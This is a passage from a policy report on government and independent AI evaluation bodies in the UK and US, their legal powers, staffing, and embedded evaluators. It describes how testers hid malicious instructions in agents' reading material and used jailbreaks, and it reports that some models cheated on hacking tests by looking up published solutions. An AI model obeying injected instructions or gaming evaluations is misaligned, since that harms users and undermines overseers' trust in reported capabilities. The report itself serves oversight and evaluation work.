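The test may also understate what the model can do, because better tools, a larger budget or a skilled human guiding it could all improve its performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes the institute's description of the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". The older model might also have succeeded with more time. Nobody measured how long human experts would take on the same network, and the institute has not yet tried other companies' models on it. The result is therefore strong evidence of fast progress between OpenAI's models, but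 only weak evidence of how they compare with people or with competitors' models.

It also exposed a problem for the institute, which took five months to build the test. De Zoete wrote that he had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". A test that every new model passes can no longer show which models are more dangerous.

### What ministers can do with a result

The test left little time for a decision. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). On 17 November OpenAI published its own safety report, which rated the model "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI launched the model at about the same time. The public learned of the institute's result two weeks later.

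OpenAI says that after the test it launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help. Only approved security professionals can use a version that refuses less. The timing is consistent with the institute's test having influenced the launch, but OpenAI had its own tests and might have done the same anyway.

Ministers could have asked OpenAI to wait, but they had no general power to compel it. The European Commission, by contrast, can restrict a model under the AI Act, and the US government used export controls against two Anthropic models in June. UK ministers can still prepare the country for attacks. After the result came out, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences. It had already worked with the institute on advice about using AI to find weaknesses and detect intruders, which the institute shared in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. Ministers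 can also use test results to decide where to spend money on security and what to require of hospitals, power companies and other essential services.

This preparation was already urgent because a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline in late November. The government said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks (Barker 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

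### The letter to the prime minister

Two days before publishing the test, the institute sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter, signed by its two directors, about a larger danger (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors told him that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement.

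They concluded that, on the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they again described themselves as "highly uncertain". They also warned that current safety techniques have serious limitations and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

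Burnham received the letter on 29 November. The next day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, and his office published the letter that afternoon. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange, in which Burnham said that recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter, but in the transcript they are Burnham's own comment on it. The error matters because the passage he had just read stressed uncertainty, and readers could mistake his political judgement for a scientific finding.

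Burnham set out four principles: people must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong; developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI must serve the public good. He suggested that these experts might work inside the companies. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the institute's help. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

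Most of this depends on persuasion. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and work with the institute, and he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He wants to agree an international compact at the G20 summit Britain hosts in November 2027, but he accepted that the world could not wait that long to act.

The letter had a much better reception than the ones scientists at the Chicago laboratory wrote in 1945. The institute's directors had direct access to the prime minister, and he answered them in public. But Burnham, like Churchill when the codebreakers wrote to him in 1941, already agreed with most of what he read. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and said he had taken considerable advice before speaking. Nobody was required to publish or answer the letter, and a less sympathetic prime minister could have kept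 it private. It is less clear what would happen if the institute told a prime minister that a data centre deal or a partnership with an AI company was a mistake.

### Is voluntary access good enough?

Supporters of the institute can point to its achievements without legal powers. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, called it "a global asset" and credited Sunak, a Conservative, for it. It has staff who can design original tests, and it can work quickly. The November test took four days, while the EU's AI Office has two weeks just to decide whether its scientific panel's request for documents is justified.

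Companies also seem to trust the institute. OpenAI let it test an unreleased model with its cyber safeguards off and publish a result that many customers would find frightening. Companies benefit because the institute can find faults they missed, and its staff know things about weapons and attackers that few companies know. A company can also cite a government test as a sign that it is behaving responsibly.

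That last benefit worries some critics, because an institute that relies on companies to invite it to future tests has a reason to soften its findings. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened any, and the December report seems an unlikely example. But outsiders would have little chance of noticing if it had, because they usually can't see what a company asked the institute to leave out. Liam Byrne, an MP who questioned Burnham on 30 November, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that another evaluator published about its safety work.

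Voluntary access also works least well where testing is most needed, because a company that is late, short of money or worried about the result has more reason than a confident one to refuse access or allow only a few days for testing. The institute's published tests could then give too favourable a picture of the industry, because the worst-behaved companies would be missing from them.

### Proposals for a legal footing

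Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In November 2024, Kyle said he would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. Two years later, the government was still asking companies to cooperate. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

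The proposals differ in how much power they would give the institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, argued in 2024 that testing a model on its own could not establish that products built on it were safe. It wanted the AI Security Institute to become part of a wider regulatory system backed by legal powers. A 2025 petition asked Parliament to let the institute evaluate every model before it reached the British market, and to put teams of its staff inside industry regulators (Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025)). The petition had 15 signatures when the site recorded it, so it is better evidence of what a law could contain than of public demand for one.

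A law could guarantee the institute access to models, protect it from a minister who disliked its findings, require it to publish, or let it block a release. The case for guaranteed access is strong, because Google's conduct in 2025 showed that promises are unreliable. Protection from ministers is also worth having, but a law is not enough without money. The US Office of Technology Assessment still exists in law, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

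The main argument against giving the institute regulatory powers is that it would lose the cooperation it now depends on. Engineers talk more freely to researchers than to people who could fine their employer. Once lawyers were involved, a company might hand over only what the law required, and delay as long as it could. A legal right to test a model might not cover a version without safeguards, or an engineer's honest opinion about what to test. Most leading developers are American, and one of them could delay a release in Britain or decide not to release there at all. The institute might also find it harder to recruit researchers who wanted to do science rather than enforce rules.

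This is a good argument against letting the institute fine companies or block releases. It is much weaker against a basic right of access, because a company could still choose to share more than the minimum. British aviation already works similarly. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which sits inside the transport ministry as the institute sits inside the science ministry, has legal powers to collect evidence but does not punish anyone. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates the industry. An organisation that receives one of the branch's safety recommendations has 90 days to explain what it will do, or why it will do nothing.

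The comparison is imperfect because the branch usually investigates after an accident, when a company has less reason to worry about revealing its plans to competitors. But a similar law for AI could give the institute a right to see models and require companies and ministers to respond to its warnings, while leaving any decision to block a release to someone else. Europe may soon provide some evidence on whether a government loses companies' goodwill when it gains legal powers. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from the same developers since August 2026, and it should become clear over the next year or two whether they tell it less than they tell the institute.

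## The US testing centre and classified evaluation

The United States announced its AI testing body in November 2023, the same month as Britain. Like Britain's, it can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. It has had three names since then, and its budget has always been small. In June 2026 President Trump gave the most sensitive tests, which measure how well models can break into computers, to the National Security Agency (NSA), a much more powerful organisation that works in secret.

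### Why a measurement laboratory

The testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that Congress founded in 1901 to give the country reliable weights and measures. NIST calibrates instruments, sells reference samples that laboratories use to check their results, and writes technical guidelines, but it does not license products or issue fines.

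NIST was a sensible choice because it specialised in measurement, and in 2023 nobody had an agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model was. It was also used to getting competing companies to agree on standards. The Biden administration imposed legal requirements separately, through an executive order of October 2023 that made developers tell the Commerce Department about their largest training runs. Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, but the institute survived.

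Much of the centre's work is guidance. For example, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a draft about making tests of language models valid and repeatable. Developers face no penalty for ignoring such guidance. Guidance and tests have more effect when a large customer, such as the federal government, relies on them. According to NIST, the centre has an agreement to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate models before federal offices use them.

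### Three names

The US AI Safety Institute, as it was first called, had a broad remit that included ways to authenticate AI-generated content. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in Biden's White House, became its director in early 2024. Paul Christiano, who had advised the British taskforce, became its head of AI safety. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. The institute soon used its access to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart, the first joint evaluation by the two governments, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

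Kelly left in February 2025. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained about "censorship and regulations" in the announcement, as CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports. The centre became industry's main point of contact in the government. It was to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to check foreign models for hidden weaknesses. It was also to oppose foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome to American companies, an odd task for a body that is supposed to measure those companies' products impartially.

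The change was smaller in practice than the announcement suggested. The centre stayed in NIST and still relied on voluntary agreements. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described it as a continuation of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Companies also kept cooperating. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had found two new flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

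CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, after an executive order of 29 September put the term "super intelligence" into government use. NASA is also revising its communications to include the term, according to the web page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024, since updated). CAISSI's mission, as stated in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

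### Testing Chinese models

The centre has published some of its most detailed results on Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. In September 2025 it released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its staff ran them on their own servers and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks (sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method). The best American model outscored the DeepSeek models on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

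The testers also examined how easily someone could misuse the models. They gave AI agents ordinary jobs and hid malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, some of them sent phishing emails or gave away passwords. When testers made openly harmful requests using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

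Lutnick said the evaluation showed that American AI dominated. The security results are a good reason not to give a DeepSeek agent access to sensitive files, but they are weak evidence of whether the American models are safe. The centre receives unreleased American models in confidence and publishes much less about them than about foreign ones, so its public record will tend to make foreign models look worse.

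In 2026 CAISI began to estimate how far Chinese developers were behind the frontier, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), finished 22 days after that model's release, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. These results are broadly consistent with the British institute's estimates for the same two models, a comparison outsiders can make only because both bodies published their results.

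### The Associated Press account

By August 2026 the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. In November the Associated Press described some disorder at the centre, which had lost staff and had no permanent head. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

In April, the government hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the centre's director and fired him within days. The Washington Post's sources said officials had pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, at a time when the administration was fighting with the company, according to Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, a Ukrainian summary of the American coverage. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.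 Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), without a public explanation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could change or bury findings that would embarrass the industry, though the AP story gives no example of this. An informal arrangement leaves few records, and staff who expect a bad reaction may soften a report before anyone asks them to.

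Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit, because the centre had little visible part in the summer's main decisions. Its parent, the Commerce Department, imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models and lifted them by the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's security plans. In July the White House began a programme to coordinate repairs to software flaws, and Sizov notes that the centre was not among the agencies it named.

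Informal reporting is much more worrying at a centre that has stopped publishing. Britain's testers also have a direct route to the head of government, which has probably helped them, but they publish many of their results, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if private advice and public findings differ.

That silence has since partly ended. On 24 November, about two weeks after the story, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. NIST's list of the centre's work also includes new guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. None of these shows whether the centre is free to publish an unwelcome result about an American company.

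### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It covers AI models with advanced cyber capabilities, meaning those that could be very useful for attacking or defending computer systems. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process with five steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark for these capabilities. They had 60 days, until 1 August.
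2. They set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, and each of those becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

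An earlier draft of the executive order would have allowed 90 days of access instead of 30, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order states that it does not authorise a licensing system, so the government cannot use it to make a developer wait for permission.

Developers cannot opt out of the label, even if they refuse to hand over a model. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that the NSA decides through a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives a company no right to challenge one in court. Developers may also feel pressure to take the voluntary steps, because the order leaves the government's other powers intact and the government used export controls against Anthropic in the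 same month.

The order gives NIST a minor role. NIST's director is among the officials consulted on the design of the system, but the NSA director does not have to consult NIST's director before labelling a model. The order does not mention CAISI, whose mission allows it to lead only unclassified evaluations.

Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about the best models would also make government systems a more attractive target for spies. The order provides no new money for this work.

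The choice of trusted partners could also cause disputes, because early access is valuable. A bank that got a powerful model a month before its competitors could fix its own systems first, and might learn a good deal about theirs. In October the Federation of American Scientists published Mingyan Liu's complaint that the government had no public criteria for choosing partners. Liu wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. This could be done without revealing anything about the benchmark.

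### Tests that outsiders cannot check

There are good reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret. The questions and answers of a public test tend to end up in the training data of new models, so a high score may show only that a model has seen the test before. The NSA also knows about attack methods and unpatched flaws that it could not publish without helping criminals. A test that uses this knowledge may be much more realistic than anything a university could build. Secrecy may also reassure companies that their unreleased models will not leak to competitors.

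The main drawback of classified testing is that mistakes are harder to find. CAISI reviewed records of its own tests and found that some models had cheated. Some of these had looked up published solutions to hacking exercises online, which made them seem more skilled than they were. The centre described the problem publicly, so other testers could look for it in their own results. The NSA's testers may be just as careful, but nobody outside the government could tell if they had missed something similar.

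NIST and its predecessor have worked with the NSA on secret judgements before, with mixed results. In the 1970s the NSA helped with a new data encryption standard and kept the reasons for parts of the design secret. Many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful codebreaking method and found that the suspicious parts resisted it unusually well. The NSA had already known about the method and had protected the standard against it, but it had also favoured a short key that later made the standard easy to break.

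The second case went worse. In 2006 NIST approved several methods of generating random numbers for encryption, including one that the NSA had promoted. A year later two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain of its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strongly suggested that this was deliberate. NIST withdrew the method, and outside advisers told it to hire enough cryptographers to judge the NSA's advice for itself. The researchers could find the weakness because the standard was public, but nobody outside the government can examine a classified benchmark in this way.

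The NSA's other work adds a conflict of interest, because the agency both protects the government's most sensitive networks and breaks into foreign ones. A model that is very good at hacking is a danger the agency should warn about, but also a tool it may want to use. This conflict need not bias the agency's tests, but it is a reason to have someone else check them.

There is a strong case for keeping the test questions secret, but a much weaker one for keeping the rest of the evaluation secret. Without helping an attacker, the NSA could publish how it scores models, how often repeated tests give the same result, and how many models it has labelled. CAISI could run unclassified tests on the same models. If the two sets of tests ranked the models very differently, someone with access to both would know to ask why. Outside assessors with security clearances could also check the benchmark itself.

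### Action in Congress

Congress has funded the centre but has not defined its role in law. In 2024 committees in both chambers approved bills to establish the institute by statute, and dozens of companies and advocacy groups urged Congress to pass one, but neither became law. The Biden administration had asked for about $50 million for the institute for 2025, but the institute's budget stayed at around $10 million. OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. Developers may want this partly because one competent federal tester would strengthen their case against having to comply with many different state laws.

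Other bills would make testing compulsory, though not always at NIST. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing programme at the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that released an advanced model without taking part. The Congressional Research Service lists two later proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which is mainly about discrimination, would require evaluations of certain systems before use. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set rules for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models.

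A much more modest law would deal with most of what went wrong in 2026. It could give the centre's director a fixed term, require a public version of each evaluation, and put any reporting to the White House on the record. Companies would have little reason to stop cooperating, because the centre still could not fine them or block a release. Congress does not appear to have passed either kind of law by early December 2026.

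## Secondments, fellowships and hiring

In April 2026 the US government hired a former Anthropic researcher to run its testing centre and removed him within days, reportedly because of where he had worked. A government that rules out everyone who has worked for a developer has few candidates left. Governments can hire scientists permanently, or borrow them for a few days or a few years while another organisation keeps their job open or pays their salary.

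| Route | Usual length | Who employs and pays | Ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Up to 2 years, plus 2 more | The home employer keeps the job open and agrees with the agency how to split the cost | Federal conflict-of-interest laws |
| Special government employee | Up to 130 days in any 365 | The agency, with or without pay; an outside salary can continue | Most federal rules, some in a weaker form |
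| Fellowship in Congress | About a year | A scientific society or charity | The rules of the House or Senate |
| Secondment to a British department | Up to about 2 years | The home employer, which the department usually reimburses | The secondment agreement and civil service standards |
| Ordinary US federal job | Open-ended | The agency | All federal rules, including a ban on outside pay for government work |

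### Borrowing people

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profits. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) requires the person to have held a career post for at least 90 days. After four continuous years on loan, they must return to their employer for at least twelve months. Either side can end the loan early. Companies are not eligible, so an agency cannot use the Act to borrow the engineers who build OpenAI's models.

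Agencies negotiate with a secondee's home employer over who pays what, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Professors who stay on their university's payroll may earn more than the civil servants they work with. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Science Foundation, which relies heavily on borrowed academics, reported that 184 of them cost about $6.7 million a year more than permanent staff would have, or roughly $36,000 each.

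Under the personnel office's 2008 guidance, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, agencies should not offer borrowed staff permanent jobs or use the scheme for career changes. This reassures universities that their staff will return, but it is a problem for an agency that wants to keep a good AI specialist.

An expert who can spare only part of the year can become a special government employee. Congress created this category in 1962 so that agencies could use outsiders without making them give up their careers. The Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006) explains that most ethics rules still apply to them. They can stay on a company's payroll, but they need a waiver to work on a matter that affects their own finances. Independent contractors generally fall outside the ethics laws, according to *Special Government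 Employees*, so a paid contractor may face fewer rules than an unpaid adviser doing similar work.

Agencies apply the 130-day limit by estimating in advance how many days someone will work. The federal ethics office has advised that someone who unexpectedly works longer can remain a special government employee until the 365 days are over. When Elon Musk worked for President Trump in 2025, the campaign group Public Citizen took a stricter view in *Ethics Rules that Apply to SGEs and Elon Musk*, arguing that once he passed the limit, the government would have to treat him as a regular employee or a contractor.

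Company-paid staff have an older precedent. In both world wars, American executives helped run the war economy for a dollar a year while their companies kept paying them. The token dollar got round a law that generally stopped agencies from accepting free work. In January 1942 a Senate committee under Harry Truman complained that these men could not help seeing problems as their companies did. Donald Nelson, who ran war production, replied that he could not get enough experts on government pay, and the committee reluctantly gave way. In June 2025 the US Army similarly made four technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's head of product, part-time officers in its reserve.

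British departments can borrow staff directly from companies. The secondee remains the company's employee, and a written agreement covers secrecy and conflicts of interest. This gives Britain a wider choice of people than the American loan scheme, but it brings company employees into the departments that make policy on their industry.

### Fellowships

In a fellowship, an outside organisation chooses scientists and a government office hosts them. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run the best-known programme since 1973. Its fellows normally have a doctorate and spend a year in Congress or up to two in an agency. Scientific societies pay most of the fellows in Congress, while agencies pay their own. Rush Holt, the congressman who tried to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, first worked in Congress on a fellowship of this kind in 1982. TechCongress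 has placed engineers and computer scientists in congressional offices since 2016, and does not require a doctorate.

The Horizon Fellowship concentrates on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. It places people in agencies, Congress and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026). Fellows need no policy experience and get ten weeks of part-time training before their placements, according to a notice from Rutgers University. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists pay for the 2026 intake at $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, plus money for health care and moving.

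The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* is a much smaller commitment, for people with a policy idea. Fellows work part-time from September 2026 to February 2027 for a $5,000 stipend. They are affiliated with the federation, not the government, and try to persuade officials to adopt their proposals. The 2026 group came from 3,700 applicants, according to the federation's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). So many people want to work on AI policy that the main shortage is probably of paid posts, at least below the most senior technical level.

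The evidence on results mostly covers where people went next. AAAS has reported that 40 to 50 per cent of its fellows stay in policy work, while the rest return to their old field or try something new. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that over 90 per cent of Horizon fellows move into full-time policy or government jobs. That figure comes from an online directory, and "policy" includes think tanks, so the share who stay in government must be lower. People who apply for such fellowships also already want policy careers. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, though even that would not show whether a fellow improved any decision. A programme with 3,700 applicants could easily run such a comparison.

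### What a researcher gives up

A machine-learning researcher at a leading American developer might earn $400,000 a year, excluding shares. Anthropic's job adverts in 2025 gave a range of $315,000 to $560,000 for many research posts. The same researcher would earn about $197,000 at the top of the main US civil service scale. Agencies can pay up to about $250,000 for a few critical posts, but only with special approval.

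AISI has its own exception to normal civil service pay. In 2025 it advertised senior technical posts at up to £145,000 (about $189,000 at $1.30 to the pound). Of this, £68,770 was a normal civil service salary and the rest was a "technical talent allowance". The employer also pays about £20,000 a year into a pension. The allowance roughly doubles what the institute could otherwise offer, but only brings British pay up to the American maximum.

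Over a two-year posting in Washington, the researcher would give up about $406,000 in salary, or about $1 million in total if the company also granted shares worth $300,000 a year. Enough researchers will probably accept such a loss to staff a good testing team, judging by AISI's recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Funders, former employers and lost time

The most common objection to fellowships is that outsiders fund them. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. The programme's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Dustin Moskovitz, who provided most of the foundation's money, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Critics thought the fellows would draw attention away from problems such as discrimination and towards rules that suited the largest developers.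 That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for six AI fellows whom AAAS placed in Senate offices.

The programmes replied that funders did not choose the fellows' placements or direct their work. House rules also bar members from giving a fellow duties that benefit the organisation paying the fellow. These safeguards address orders from funders, which are probably rare. They do less about selection, because a foundation that pays for people worried about catastrophe will get more of them into government without telling anyone what to think. Congress could avoid the problem by paying the fellows itself. Longterm Wiki puts a Horizon intake at 27 people, and paying that many full salaries would cost about $3 million a year, less than a third of the US testing centre's budget.

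Another worry is that staff will return to the companies they helped to regulate. In 2013 a British parliamentary committee criticised the four biggest accountancy firms for lending staff to the government to advise on new tax laws, then advising clients on how to use those laws. Its chair, Margaret Hodge, compared this to a poacher turning gamekeeper and then poacher again. The firms said that their staff had given only technical advice. Even if so, staff who watch officials write a rule learn where it is weak.

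American law restricts people on government postings both when they join and when they leave. For a year after joining, an official has what the Office of Government Ethics calls a "covered relationship" with a former employer. A researcher who moved from Anthropic to the testing centre would normally need permission to test Anthropic's models during that year, which is half of a two-year posting. This is a sensible precaution, but it can stop the centre from using new recruits on the models they know best.

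Former officials can never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they worked on, such as a contract. The law mostly restricts contact with the government and does not stop anyone from taking a job, so a tester could leave the centre for a developer and help it prepare for the centre's next round of tests. Some presidents have made their appointees pledge to accept further restrictions, but a new president can drop these pledges. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* collects the ones that Obama, Trump and Biden used.

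Slow security clearances waste much of a short posting. In 2024 and 2025, a typical top-secret clearance took around eight months, so a one-year fellow who needed one might get it with four months left. Agencies can grant temporary clearances or start the checks before the person arrives. They could also clear a group of outside scientists in advance, as the Pentagon and the Energy Department have long done with JASON.

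An office also loses knowledge when short postings end. Someone who spends a year learning why a test gives misleading results may take that knowledge back to a university. The usual argument for short postings is that turnover brings in new ideas. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency, deliberately keeps most of its programme managers for only three to five years, but it also has permanent officials and long-serving contractors who know how the agency works. A testing centre with few permanent staff and no permanent director would find it much harder to rely on temporary staff.

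### Bank examiners

Governments can also post their own staff inside companies, as American bank supervisors do. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams at the largest ones all year. The agency pays its examiners from the fees it charges banks, so no examiner's salary depends on the bank they inspect.

A team plans which parts of the bank to examine each year, such as mortgage lending or computer security. Examiners read internal risk reports, check samples of loans and question managers. They have a legal right to see the bank's records. If they find a weakness, they tell the bank in writing what it must fix, and the board of directors has to make sure it does. They also rate the bank from 1 to 5. If the bank does too little, the agency can fine it, order it to change its practices or remove managers.

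Nearly all of this is secret. The public does not see the ratings, and a bank that published its own would break the law. Secrecy encourages banks to be frank and helps avoid runs on weak ones, but it also hides the examiners' mistakes. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London, although about 65 of the agency's examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information out of its reports, and that the examiners had not followed up warnings that traders were breaking their risk limits.

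People who work inside a bank for years may also start to see things as its managers do. The agency moves its lead examiners to a different bank about every five years. One of them took a job at Riggs Bank, which was later caught up in a money-laundering scandal. In 2004, Congress then banned senior examiners from working for a bank they had supervised until a year after they left the government.

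### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", citing bank supervision as a precedent. The evaluators who have since moved into Anthropic and OpenAI work for non-profits and private firms rather than governments, and they are there because the developers agreed to let them in.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six people from METR have company equipment, desks and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can remove information that falls into categories agreed in advance, but it also decides what falls into them. These terms are better than those for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in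 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had the right to block that review completely, though it removed nothing.

The first large test of the redaction rules came in November. METR had studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question close to one AISI's directors raised with the British prime minister that month. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers.

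That may be a good reason, but readers now have to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR could at least say that the redactions mattered and describe what kind of evidence was missing. A bank examiner could not publish even that much. But according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, which is roughly half a year's work for one person.

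METR took no money from Anthropic for the study, although it used free access to Anthropic's models. By contrast, Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to test models and safeguards, although Anthropic itself said that pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture therefore has a strong commercial reason not to upset Anthropic, so its favourable findings will deserve less weight than METR's.

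OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to review how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each person, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the ones outsiders know least about. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

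Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, sits on the EU's scientific panel, and his organisation needs OpenAI's permission to continue this work.

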